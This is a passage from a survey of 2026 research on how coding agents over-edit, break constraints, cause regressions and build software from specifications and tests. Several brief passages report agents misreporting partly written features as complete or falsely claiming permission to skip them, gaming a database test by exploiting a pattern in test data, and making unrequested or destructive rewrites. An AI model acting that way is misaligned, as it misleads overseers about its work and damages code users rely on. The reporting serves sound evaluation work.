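In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), the Microsoft researchers Goel, Steenhoek and Hu measured how common such extras are in 7,660 patches that had passed their tasks' tests. Eighteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had written the patches in GitHub's Copilot CLI, 6,728 of them for SWE-bench Verified and the rest for DeepSWE, a collection of longer tasks. The researchers split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. In the shop example, the block about spaces would count as unneeded, but the lower-case block wouldn't, because undoing it makes a test fail.

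On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer outside test files. With test files included, the ratio was 2.33, but that figure counts the models' tests and not the developers'.

On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. Patches with only one block lower this average, since undoing that block nearly always brings the bug back. About a quarter of all the agents' code blocks across all patches were unneeded.

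A block that the tests don't need may still be useful. To check this for 3,559 such blocks, Goel and colleagues had a model write short scripts that called the code with the block, without it, and with the developer's patch instead.

| What the scripts showed | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The block made no difference | 408 | 11.5% |
| It made a difference, and the developer's patch behaved as if it had the block | 1,263 | 35.5% |
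| It made a difference, and the developer's patch behaved as if it lacked the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| It made a difference, and the developer's patch gave mixed results or matched neither version | 302 | 8.5% |

About 89% of the blocks changed behaviour. A second model checked 388 of them and put the share at 81%, compared with 89% for the first model on the same blocks. Goel and colleagues call their count of unneeded code an upper bound because of the cases in the second row of the table. In those cases the developer had made the same change, so it was probably wanted and the tests had missed it.

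The method can also undercount unnecessary changes. If an agent needlessly renames a function and updates a call to it in another block, undoing either block alone breaks the program, so both count as needed. A block with one necessary line and nine unnecessary ones also counts as needed. Gaps in the tests can only make the figure too high, but these errors can make it too low, so it is not an overall upper bound.

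Whether agents or developers make a larger share of unneeded changes depends on the check. Judged by the tests alone, 88.7% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. The stronger check also counts a block as needed if the developer's patch makes the same change in behaviour, which raises the figures to 92.5% for agents and 97.0% for developers.

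But the stronger check uses the developer's patch as its standard, so it automatically counts every block in that patch that changes behaviour as needed. When Goel and colleagues counted every behavioural change as needed for both groups, agents were again slightly ahead, with 97.8% to the developers' 97.0%. None of these comparisons settles whether agents make more unwanted changes than people do.

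The third row of the table is more useful for judging predictability. It shows that for every 100 patches, about 24 code blocks changed behaviour that the developer had left alone, and each was in a patch that passed every test. Models also differed more than their scores suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

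### Constraints stated in the request

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent what it must preserve. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using requirements that maintainers had raised in real code reviews.

One review concerned a change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output under some conditions. The first version did this but changed the form of a schema in Pydantic's public interface. A reviewer objected that this would break code that relied on the old form and suggested adding a parameter instead, which the contributor did. Both versions would pass a test of the new feature alone. Distinguishing them requires another test that uses the schema the way older code does.

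He and colleagues used language models to turn such comments into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task has a planted bug, a functional test for the repair, a constraint in plain English and a hidden test for the constraint. It also has two reference repairs, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both, which shows that a repair can fix the bug without meeting the constraint.

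Four models received the issue and the constraint. Of their 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the constraint. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 67 of its 227 (30%).

Some of these failures are not side effects. For example, one constraint requires the error message for an unsupported data type to name the type, which only adds a detail to the request. The compatibility constraints are closer to a frame condition, and the three stronger models broke them in 23% to 29% of the repairs that passed the functional test.

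When He and colleagues stated the constraint in the prompt, about two thirds of the repairs that passed the functional tests satisfied it, compared with about half when they left it out. However, GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug itself in 61.7% of tasks with the constraint stated, down from 71.6% without it. Each model tried each task only once in each condition, so chance may explain part of this. Even with the constraint stated, about a third of the repairs that passed the tests violated it.

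### When nothing is left to fix

Unlike a compiler run twice on the same source code, a coding agent may make further changes when asked to fix an issue that has already been fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the developers' fixes for 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original issues. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could add tests or documentation. The five models tested, all recent in spring 2026, changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

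Gloaguen and colleagues had another model classify what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Among the runs with unnecessary edits, 87% included a fix for a similar problem that the issue hadn't described, and 47% included an edit that had no effect.

Instructions made a large difference, though not always the expected one. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
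|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Under the last two instructions, Sonnet recognized about equally often that somebody had already fixed the bug (79.5% and 81.0% of runs). The important difference was that the last instruction explicitly allowed it to do nothing.

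This permission also made Sonnet more likely to leave code alone when it needed work. In 150 other tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a weaker model's faulty fix instead of the developer's. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 71% of these tasks when given only the issue, and in 81% when also given permission to change nothing.

Sonnet also left correct code alone less often when it lacked the project's version history and a ready-made environment for running tests, in 50% of cases instead of 65%. Adding a passing test for the fixed bug raised the figure to 72.7%, so Sonnet still made unnecessary edits in more than a quarter of cases.

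Other files in a codebase can also prompt unwanted changes. Many projects have a file called AGENTS.md with standing instructions for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that when this file no longer matched the code, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated instructions in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. In one project, it replaced a data type with plain text constants, so the original tests could no longer find the type.

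Those tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites, so regression tests would have caught most of the rewrites. Adding one sentence of instruction prevented all of them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence. The example is awkward for spec-driven development because AGENTS.md is itself a kind of specification, and following it caused the damage.

### Building on earlier changes

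Each patch becomes part of the codebase that the next one starts from. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) assembled 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each worked through the chains eight times. The models received no feedback and couldn't see the scoring tests.

In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, at least one request broke a test that had previously passed. If all 20 requests carried the same independent risk, each would have a 1.3% to 2.8% chance of breaking a test, which a developer who tries an agent on a few tasks could easily miss. The broken test usually belonged to a request the agent had handled earlier.

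The results also varied between attempts at the same chain. For the average model, 51% of attempts ended with every test passing, but 71% of chains ended that way in at least one of eight attempts. At least a fifth of the chains therefore succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Part of the reason is that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 94% of new requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89% when one was, and 69% when three or more were. Some of this decline arises because hard requests tend to cluster. But when Cuadron and Gupta gave the models the same requests on the developers' version of the code, the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than after an undetected mistake.

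That could mean either that agents write code that is hard to build on or that they build on code that is already wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They collected 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of the agent's own. The task, agent and tests were the same in both cases. Using five agent systems and two models, they obtained 1,996 pairs of runs.

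Agents completed the new request and passed all earlier requests' tests in 33.6% of cases when they started from the developers' code, and in 19.6% when they started from their own. In two thirds of the pairs, however, the agent's code already failed tests of an earlier request, often because the agent had never completed that request. In the other third, agents succeeded about as often with their own code (56.6%) as with the developers' (54.3%), and the difference could be due to chance.

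Cuadron and Gupta found much the same with newer models. When the existing code had passed all its tests, the average success rate was only one percentage point lower if an agent had written it.

This is good news for teams with thorough regression tests, because they can keep the tests of earlier requests and run them after every patch, which the agents in both experiments couldn't do. But repairs can also break working code. When Cuadron and Gupta let the agent try once more after each failure, telling it only that verification had failed, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The share of chains in which at least one passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

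### Finding the tests at risk

In a large codebase, running every test before submitting a patch can take too long. An agent that runs only the tests near the files it changed may not test the pages that call those files. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) presents a tool that works out which tests a patch could affect, a method known as test impact analysis.

The tool first reads all the Python files without running them and records which functions call which, which files import which, and which tests belong to which code. It often has to infer the last of these from names, for example that `test_cart.py` tests `cart.py`. When some files change, it scores each test by

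score = 0.7 × w + 0.3 × c,

where w depends on the kind of connection between the test and the changed code, and c on how trustworthy that connection is. A test that directly targets the changed code has w = 0.95 and c = 1, which gives 0.965. A test that reaches it through one to three further calls scores about 0.66, and one that merely imports the changed file scores about 0.49. The agent gets a text file that lists the related tests for each source file, and has to run those tests and repair any that fail.

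In the shop, a change to `total` would add the checkout page's test to the list, because the page calls `total`. The tool follows calls and imports, so it misses cases where two functions affect each other only through a database table. It also misses connections that arise only while the program runs.

Alonso and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a small Qwen model running on ordinary consumer hardware.

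| Instructions | Patches produced | Previously passing tests that failed | Patches that broke at least one test | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 30% | 31 |
| Write tests first | 75 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 33% | 31 |
| Write tests first, with the list of related tests | 74 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 33% | 29 |

Regressions were 70% lower with the list, but two tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. In one, the plain agent broke all 322 regression tests and the agent with the list broke 12. In the other, the plain agent broke all 80 and the agent with the list submitted nothing. With test-first instructions alone, the agent broke more tests than the plain agent did, but most of those failures came from three Django tasks in which every regression test failed. The share of patches that broke something didn't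 fall at all.

The number of tasks without a patch rose from 14 to 26. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent withheld patches when the list showed a risk. However, 25 tasks also ended without a patch when the agent had test-first instructions but no list, so the instructions are a likelier cause. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that telling this model to write tests first did not protect existing behaviour. The researchers tested only small models, so it is unknown whether this holds for a leading one.

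### What more tests would catch

Tests revealed the regressions in these experiments, so a team with the same tests could have caught them. The unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues found are harder to catch because, by definition, undoing them makes no test fail. Most of them did change behaviour, though, so a fuller test suite could in principle have detected them.

To see how thorough the tests were, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in patched code. The existing regression tests in the relevant files caught 45.6% of them, the tests that the agents had added caught 68.1%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests were weakest on the unrequested changes, catching only 31.2% of the bugs in unneeded code, compared with 73.2% in needed code.

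An agent can also write a test that fails if someone corrects the agent's mistake, as the rounding test for program C would. In one case from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, the agent deleted an interface that the project still required and wrote a test to confirm that it was gone. The new test passed, but a file of tests that had passed before the deletion now failed.

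A team might instead delete every block of a patch that its tests pass without. Goel and colleagues tried this on 2,495 patches, using the agent's tests and the project's regression tests. This method removed 67% of the unneeded code blocks, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. When the researchers asked models to justify each block and delete any they couldn't justify, about two thirds of the deletions were right, but the models found only about a third of the unneeded code.

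A suite with all the constraint tests from *SWE-Gate* would have rejected all 221 repairs that broke a constraint. Those tests exist because a reviewer once objected to something similar. But nobody at the shop has decided how to handle spaces around a discount code, so nobody can specify the expected result in a test for the block that ignores them.

### What they would miss

Even a complete set of tests for today's program can miss a difference that matters later. Pan and colleagues describe a case from parse_crontab, a small library that reads schedules for automatic jobs. The first request was to make it work under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the tests exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this request and for the next one.

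Later additions to the project also used `xrange`. The third request was to accept "sun", for Sunday, as the end of a weekday range. The agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version, but when it started from its own, 8 of 10 tests failed because code unrelated to the request used `xrange`, which was undefined.

No regression test could have caught this when the agent wrote the first patch, because the code that needed the name didn't exist yet. Once that code existed, any test that ran it would have exposed the fault, as would a tool that looks for undefined names. In other cases, the agent succeeded only when it started from its own earlier code. Pan and colleagues looked at 619 requests where that code had passed all its tests and hadn't already met the new request. They found 53 such cases, and 36 where the agent succeeded only when it started from the developers' version.

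Other changes affect only how hard the code is to work with. In *SlopCodeBench* (SCBench), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program from a specification and then extend it several times as the specification grew. Golatkar and colleagues took their 35 problems from this benchmark. The full version has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The specifications describe only behaviour, so the agent makes every decision about structure.

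In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by grammatical structure, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds the rules of Python into the whole program can pass every test in the first stage, but then has to rewrite much of the program.

To measure such decay, Orlanski and colleagues give each function a weight,

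weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion, which Golatkar and colleagues also reported, is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4 each. The large function weighs 160 and the others 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

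Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests for the current and earlier stages at 14.8% of stages. No model completed a whole problem without a failure. These models date from the first half of 2026.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source projects, and it rose over time in only 53% of those projects. The comparison of trends is rough because a new feature can change a small new program much more than a large, established one. Telling agents to avoid bloated code made their first versions cleaner, but in most cases the code still deteriorated as they extended it.

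It isn't clear that erosion makes later changes fail. When an agent's earlier code had passed its tests, Pan and colleagues found no link between that code's complexity and failure at the next request. But their sequences had only three changes, and they measured how well agents coped with the code, not how well people could read it. A spec-as-source team that regenerates the whole program wouldn't carry the erosion forward, but it would keep less of the old behaviour than a team that patches the existing code.

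## Reports from people who build software from specifications and tests

Some developers have built libraries, tools and parts of a web browser from specifications and test suites, and have described how it went. The purest case is whenwords, a library that contains no code. Breunig released it in January 2026 and described it in *All You Need is Specs?*

### A library without code

The library turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". It consists of a short prompt, a specification of about 500 lines, and a file of 125 test cases, each with an input and its expected output. To get the library, a user pastes the prompt into a coding agent and names a programming language. The agent reads the specification, turns the cases into tests in that language, writes five functions, and keeps working until every test passes.

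Breunig tried this in seven languages and reports that Claude succeeded in all of them on the first attempt. The task suits the method because the functions are small, need few other libraries, use a well-defined standard for time and don't have to be fast.

Breunig would not trust a database built this way. SQLite, a widely used database, has 51,445 tests, about 400 times as many as whenwords. Breunig also describes problems that arise after the first build. If somebody edits the specification to fix a fault in the Elixir version, the edit may cause a fault in the Ruby version, or in the Ruby version that a different agent writes. Checking four agents in 20 languages would take 80 builds for every edit. A supplier may also be unable to reproduce a customer's bug, because the customer's agent wrote a program that nobody else has. Breunig predicts, without measurements, that the programs will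 differ more as specifications grow.

A month later, Breunig's *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* reported a contradiction between the 500-line specification and its 125 tests. After agents had built the library in seven languages, a reader went through the files and found that the specification told the agent to round up in several situations where three of the tests rounded down. The prompt requires all tests to pass, so any program that passed them had to break the written rule in those three cases. In cases the tests didn't cover, the agent could follow either the rule or the pattern in the tests. For example, if the specification rounds 1.5 hours up to 2 but a test expects 1, and no test covers 2.5 hours, two runs could both pass even though one might return 3 for 2.5 hours and the other 2.

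### Ten Linux utilities built from their manuals

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) tried the method on larger programs. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities, including the search tool grep, the file viewer less, and make, which works out what a software project has to compile and in what order. The new versions ranged from about 400 to 20,000 lines of C. The agents used the manuals as the specification and could not read or run the original programs.

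The agents turned each manual into a checklist of features and derived tests from the checklist, adding the original project's tests where these were public. They then designed the program and wrote it one checklist item at a time. Other agents, each starting with a clean context, checked the program against the manual and then looked for security faults. When the manual was unclear, a person decided what the program should do, sometimes by running the original.

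The new make passed all the tests that the agents had written and more than 20 rounds of audit, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. Adding the missing features took about another week.

The audits, more than 20 in all, were weaker evidence than their number suggests because they weren't independent. They were based on the same manual, checklist and tests that the agent used to write the code, so anything an agent left out of the checklist at the start was likely to be missing from the program and the tests too. If the audits had been independent, and each had a 20% chance of revealing a particular missing feature, 20 audits would all miss it only about 1% of the time.

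Some gaps are in the manual itself. The manual for tnftp, a file-transfer program, doesn't cover character encoding, so no test derived from it would have required the agents' version to accept accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. The original accepts them, but the agents' version silently discards them.

In other cases the manual was clear but the test was weak. The new version of `less` accepted and stored 11 command-line options but never used them. It passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests and went through four audits with this fault, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' reports didn't help, since the agents sometimes described partly written features as complete or falsely claimed they had permission to skip them.

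Upstream tests, the ones written for the original programs, come from people who have worked with those programs for years, and some of the tests required behaviour that isn't in the manuals. But these tests also have gaps. The new version of grep lacked an option documented in the manual, and neither the project's test suite nor four audits revealed the omission. Building real software is a different kind of check, because the people who wrote the Linux kernel's build files had never seen the agents' checklist and used whatever features of make they needed, in whatever combinations.

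Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports two terms from Ion Stoica and colleagues. A requirement gap is something people want but leave out of the written requirements, and a model gap is a condition that a program meets in use but its tests did not allow for. In Stoica's example, an agent made a simple database about six times faster and still passed the tests, but the database no longer stored anything. The agent used a pattern in the test data to calculate each answer on request. Nobody had written that a database must keep what users put into it (a requirement gap), and real users' data would not have followed the pattern (a model gap). A kernel build can reveal a model gap, but the character-encoding fault in tnftp is a requirement gap, and a real workload exposes it only if somebody types an accented letter.

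Shafique and colleagues also fuzzed the old and new programs, feeding them random input and counting crashes and hangs. They found 19 distinct failures in the originals and five in the agents' versions. That is good evidence that the new code is robust, but little evidence that it is complete, because a program can ignore an option without crashing or hanging. Two of the crashes are absent from the new versions partly because those versions do less. The new tnftp avoids one by not handling the user's character encoding, and the new version of dash, a command interpreter, avoids the other by rejecting an unusual construction that the original tries to process.

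One of the five failures was slow performance, although the researchers had explicitly told Claude to avoid inefficient algorithms. The new version of ptx, which makes an index of the words in a text, needed more than ten minutes for a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks. Its running time grew with the square of the file's size, so a test with a short text would have passed.

### Ports checked against large test suites

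Breunig says that creating the tests is the hardest part of starting such a project, so many developers choose software that already has tests. Developers who port a program can also compare their version with the working original.

The clearest success comes from the Ladybird web browser. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving the first stages of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. These stages translate a script into bytecode, the simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling required the new version to produce exactly the same bytecode as the old one. Claude Code and Codex wrote about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and Kling estimates that the work would have taken months by hand.

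| Test suite | Tests | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| test262, the standard suite for JavaScript | 52,898 | 0 |
| Ladybird's own regression tests | 12,461 | 0 |

Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script, so every web page became a test with the old program as the reference. If the bytecode is identical, the rest of the engine should run the script the same way. Kling found no loss of speed in the benchmarks the project tracks. Ladybird (2026) switched the Rust version on by default on all platforms in the same month.

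The result was predictable for reasons that a developer with only a specification can't reproduce. Kling chose what to port and in what order, steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and had several models search the code for mistakes. The old C++ code determined everything that a specification might have left open, including the structure of the new code. The Rust code copies the way the C++ code assigns registers, and Kling concedes that the Rust reads like a translation.

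In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust. An early version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. In passages that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says the initial work took 11 days and the change added more than a million lines. Willison calls it crucial that Bun's tests were in TypeScript. They could check either version, whereas tests written in Zig against Zig functions would have been useless for the Rust version.

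Work on Anthropic's C compiler, mentioned earlier for the 34 bugs that Regehr cites, went less smoothly. Sixteen Claude agents wrote it in Rust for about $20,000, using existing test suites and comparing their results with those of the established compiler GCC. Breunig (2026) reports in *the spec driven development triangle* that the agents reduced failures to about 1% of tests, after which each fix broke something else. Anthropic acknowledges that the compiler also produces inefficient code. Tests that compare only the output of compiled programs can't detect this, but anyone using the compiler for real work will notice it immediately.

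Breunig saw similar problems in other projects built on borrowed or derived tests. Vercel's just-bash, an imitation of the Unix command line, has outstanding test coverage, but users kept finding bugs. Pydantic's small Python interpreter at first lacked several standard modules, including the one for JSON, a common data format. Malte Ubl, who created just-bash, said an agent can produce such a port in a weekend or two, "but now you have to take care of it".

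Both the compiler and Ladybird's port had a large test suite and a reference program. But Kling's agents translated existing code and had to match it at an intermediate stage, while the compiler's agents had to find their own design. This difference may have mattered, since a skeleton helped more than further examples in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments. The compiler was also a larger job with less human direction, though, so two cases can't show which difference mattered.

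### What a single build leaves unknown

The people who built these programs also chose which ones to write about. A developer whose port failed after two weeks has less reason to publish an account of it, so nobody can work out a success rate from the published accounts. Some authors have an interest in the result. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that the Bun team works there.

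A bigger problem for judging repeatability is that almost nobody builds the same thing twice. Shafique and colleagues wrote one version of make, and a second version written from the same manual might have lacked the same features, different ones, or none. Kling's port could not be repeated exactly because the hundreds of prompts depended on what the agents had just written. Breunig's seven versions of whenwords come closest to a repeated build, but Breunig reports only that they work, not whether they agree on inputs outside the tests.

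The tests that Ladybird's port passed are evidence about the port its users now run, but a spec-as-source team also needs to know how the next build will turn out. Finding out requires varying one thing at a time and counting the results. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu does this by testing 26 different prompts on one task, implementing the compression format Zstd in Rust. One prompt adds no advice, and others ask for test-driven development, fuzzing or a particular proof tool. Luu wrote down predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as the expected one.

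### When the specification changes and the tests do not

Whenwords had a contradiction from the start, but the specification and the tests can also diverge as a project goes on. Eisele (2026), in *Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement*, gives an example made with IBM's coding assistant Bob. A period in the cart policy changed from 30 to 90 days in the design document for a shopping cart, but the code still used 30. Every old test still passed, and every link between a numbered requirement and its tests was still in place.

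The links showed that a test existed for the requirement, but not that the test expected the right number. Both the code and the tests still used 30, so they matched each other but not the specification. Suppose the owner of our shop changes the discount in the specification from 10% to 15%. The old test still expects 27 for the cart of 10 and 20, and the old program still returns it. If an agent reads the specification and corrects the program, the program returns 25.50 and the test fails. An agent told to keep all the regression tests passing might well restore the old discount.

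Formal methods have the same weakness. In another of Eisele's examples, a model checker, which explores the possible sequences of events in a simplified model, found a sequence that let two customers reserve the last item in stock. A separate machine-checked proof covered the arithmetic. Neither showed that the Java program matched the model, so Eisele kept ordinary tests and a review of whether it did.

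Breunig concluded from whenwords and its successors that specification, tests and code form a loop, because writing the code requires decisions that the specification didn't anticipate, and somebody has to add these to the specification and the tests. Breunig's prototype tool, Plumb, is meant to enforce this. When a developer saves a set of changes to the project's history, Plumb reads the changes and the conversation with the agent, and uses a language model to list the decisions it finds in them. In the shop example, a good list would include "round the total to whole cents". The save fails until the developer has approved, edited or rejected each decision, and Plumb then updates the specification. Breunig has used the tool mainly to develop the tool itself, and says that it is untested on large projects.

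### Turning a rejected patch into a rule

People often reject a patch for a reason that isn't written in any document. If they give the reason only in a chat, the AI can make the same mistake on the next run. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) propose a procedure for keeping a permanent record of these reasons. It uses a sketch, which is a specification in prose and code-like structure that starts out incomplete and grows with each rejection.

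When an expert corrects a wrong output, somebody first has to decide whether the sketch already contains the right rule. If it does, the agent broke the rule and only the code needs repair. If the rule is missing or mistaken, the case is a counterexample. A person approves the corrected output and the narrowest general rule it justifies, and the agent then revises both the sketch and the code. All approved cases go into an archive, and a selection becomes the regression suite. Before anyone looks at the next case, a program compares the new outputs with the approved ones, and a model or a person separately checks the new outputs against the sketch.

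If the shop owner rejects program B for changing the prices in the cart, the rule "Calculating a total must not change the cart" is enough. It also covers carts and discount codes that no test has used. "No function may change a cart" would be too broad, because `addItem` has to change it. The stored case would have to record the cart after the call, or B would pass the comparison again.

Castle and Rubeck tried this on a small invented application with GPT-5.4-mini. Of 14 candidate cases, eight became counterexamples. They then compared three ways of using what the agent had learned, and all three passed the eight accepted cases. On 21 cases that the agent had not seen, the results were:

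| How the final program came about | Unseen cases passed |
|---|---|
| From the accepted examples, without the evolved sketch | 14 |
| Rebuilt from the evolved sketch | 17 |
| The program kept from the original procedure | 16 |

The second row matters most for spec-as-source work because it tests whether a team could throw the code away. A fresh program built from the sketch did about as well as the one that had gone through every correction. But the test used only one model and one order of cases, and the three-case gap between the examples and the sketch could easily be chance. Even the best program failed four unseen cases after passing all the accepted ones.

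### Letting runs differ up to a checkpoint

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) describes an approach called Controlled Non-Determinism, which lets runs differ. An agent may work in any way within a bounded region, but its output is accepted only after passing an exit check. Before the run, the team fixes the conditions of the check, the prompt, the model version and the agent's permissions.

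The team also has to decide which differences matter. Let π(y) stand for the properties of a result y that later steps depend on, such as its tested behaviour, its interfaces, the files it modifies and the libraries it adds. Two results are equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′).

Programs A and B are equivalent if π covers only the returned total, but not if π also covers the cart. A team using the formula therefore has to write down which side effects it is prepared to ignore, although the formula doesn't find side effects itself.

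The exit check may accept several results that are not equivalent, so a second run can still lead to a different program. Where that would be a problem, Mandl and colleagues suggest narrowing the region, moving some decisions into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review. They report no trial of their design, but they cite experiments by Dhage on agents in regulated tasks. In those experiments, restricting the agent's tools and validating its output had mixed effects on repeatability, while checking its plan against a fixed format before it could use any tool removed the remaining variation in most set-ups.

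Where the boundary goes depends on what the agent can reach. If the agent can only change a copy of the shop's code, the team can leave its patch until the exit check. If the agent can also email customers while it tests the patch, the exit check comes too late to stop those emails, so the team has to block or approve each one before it goes out.
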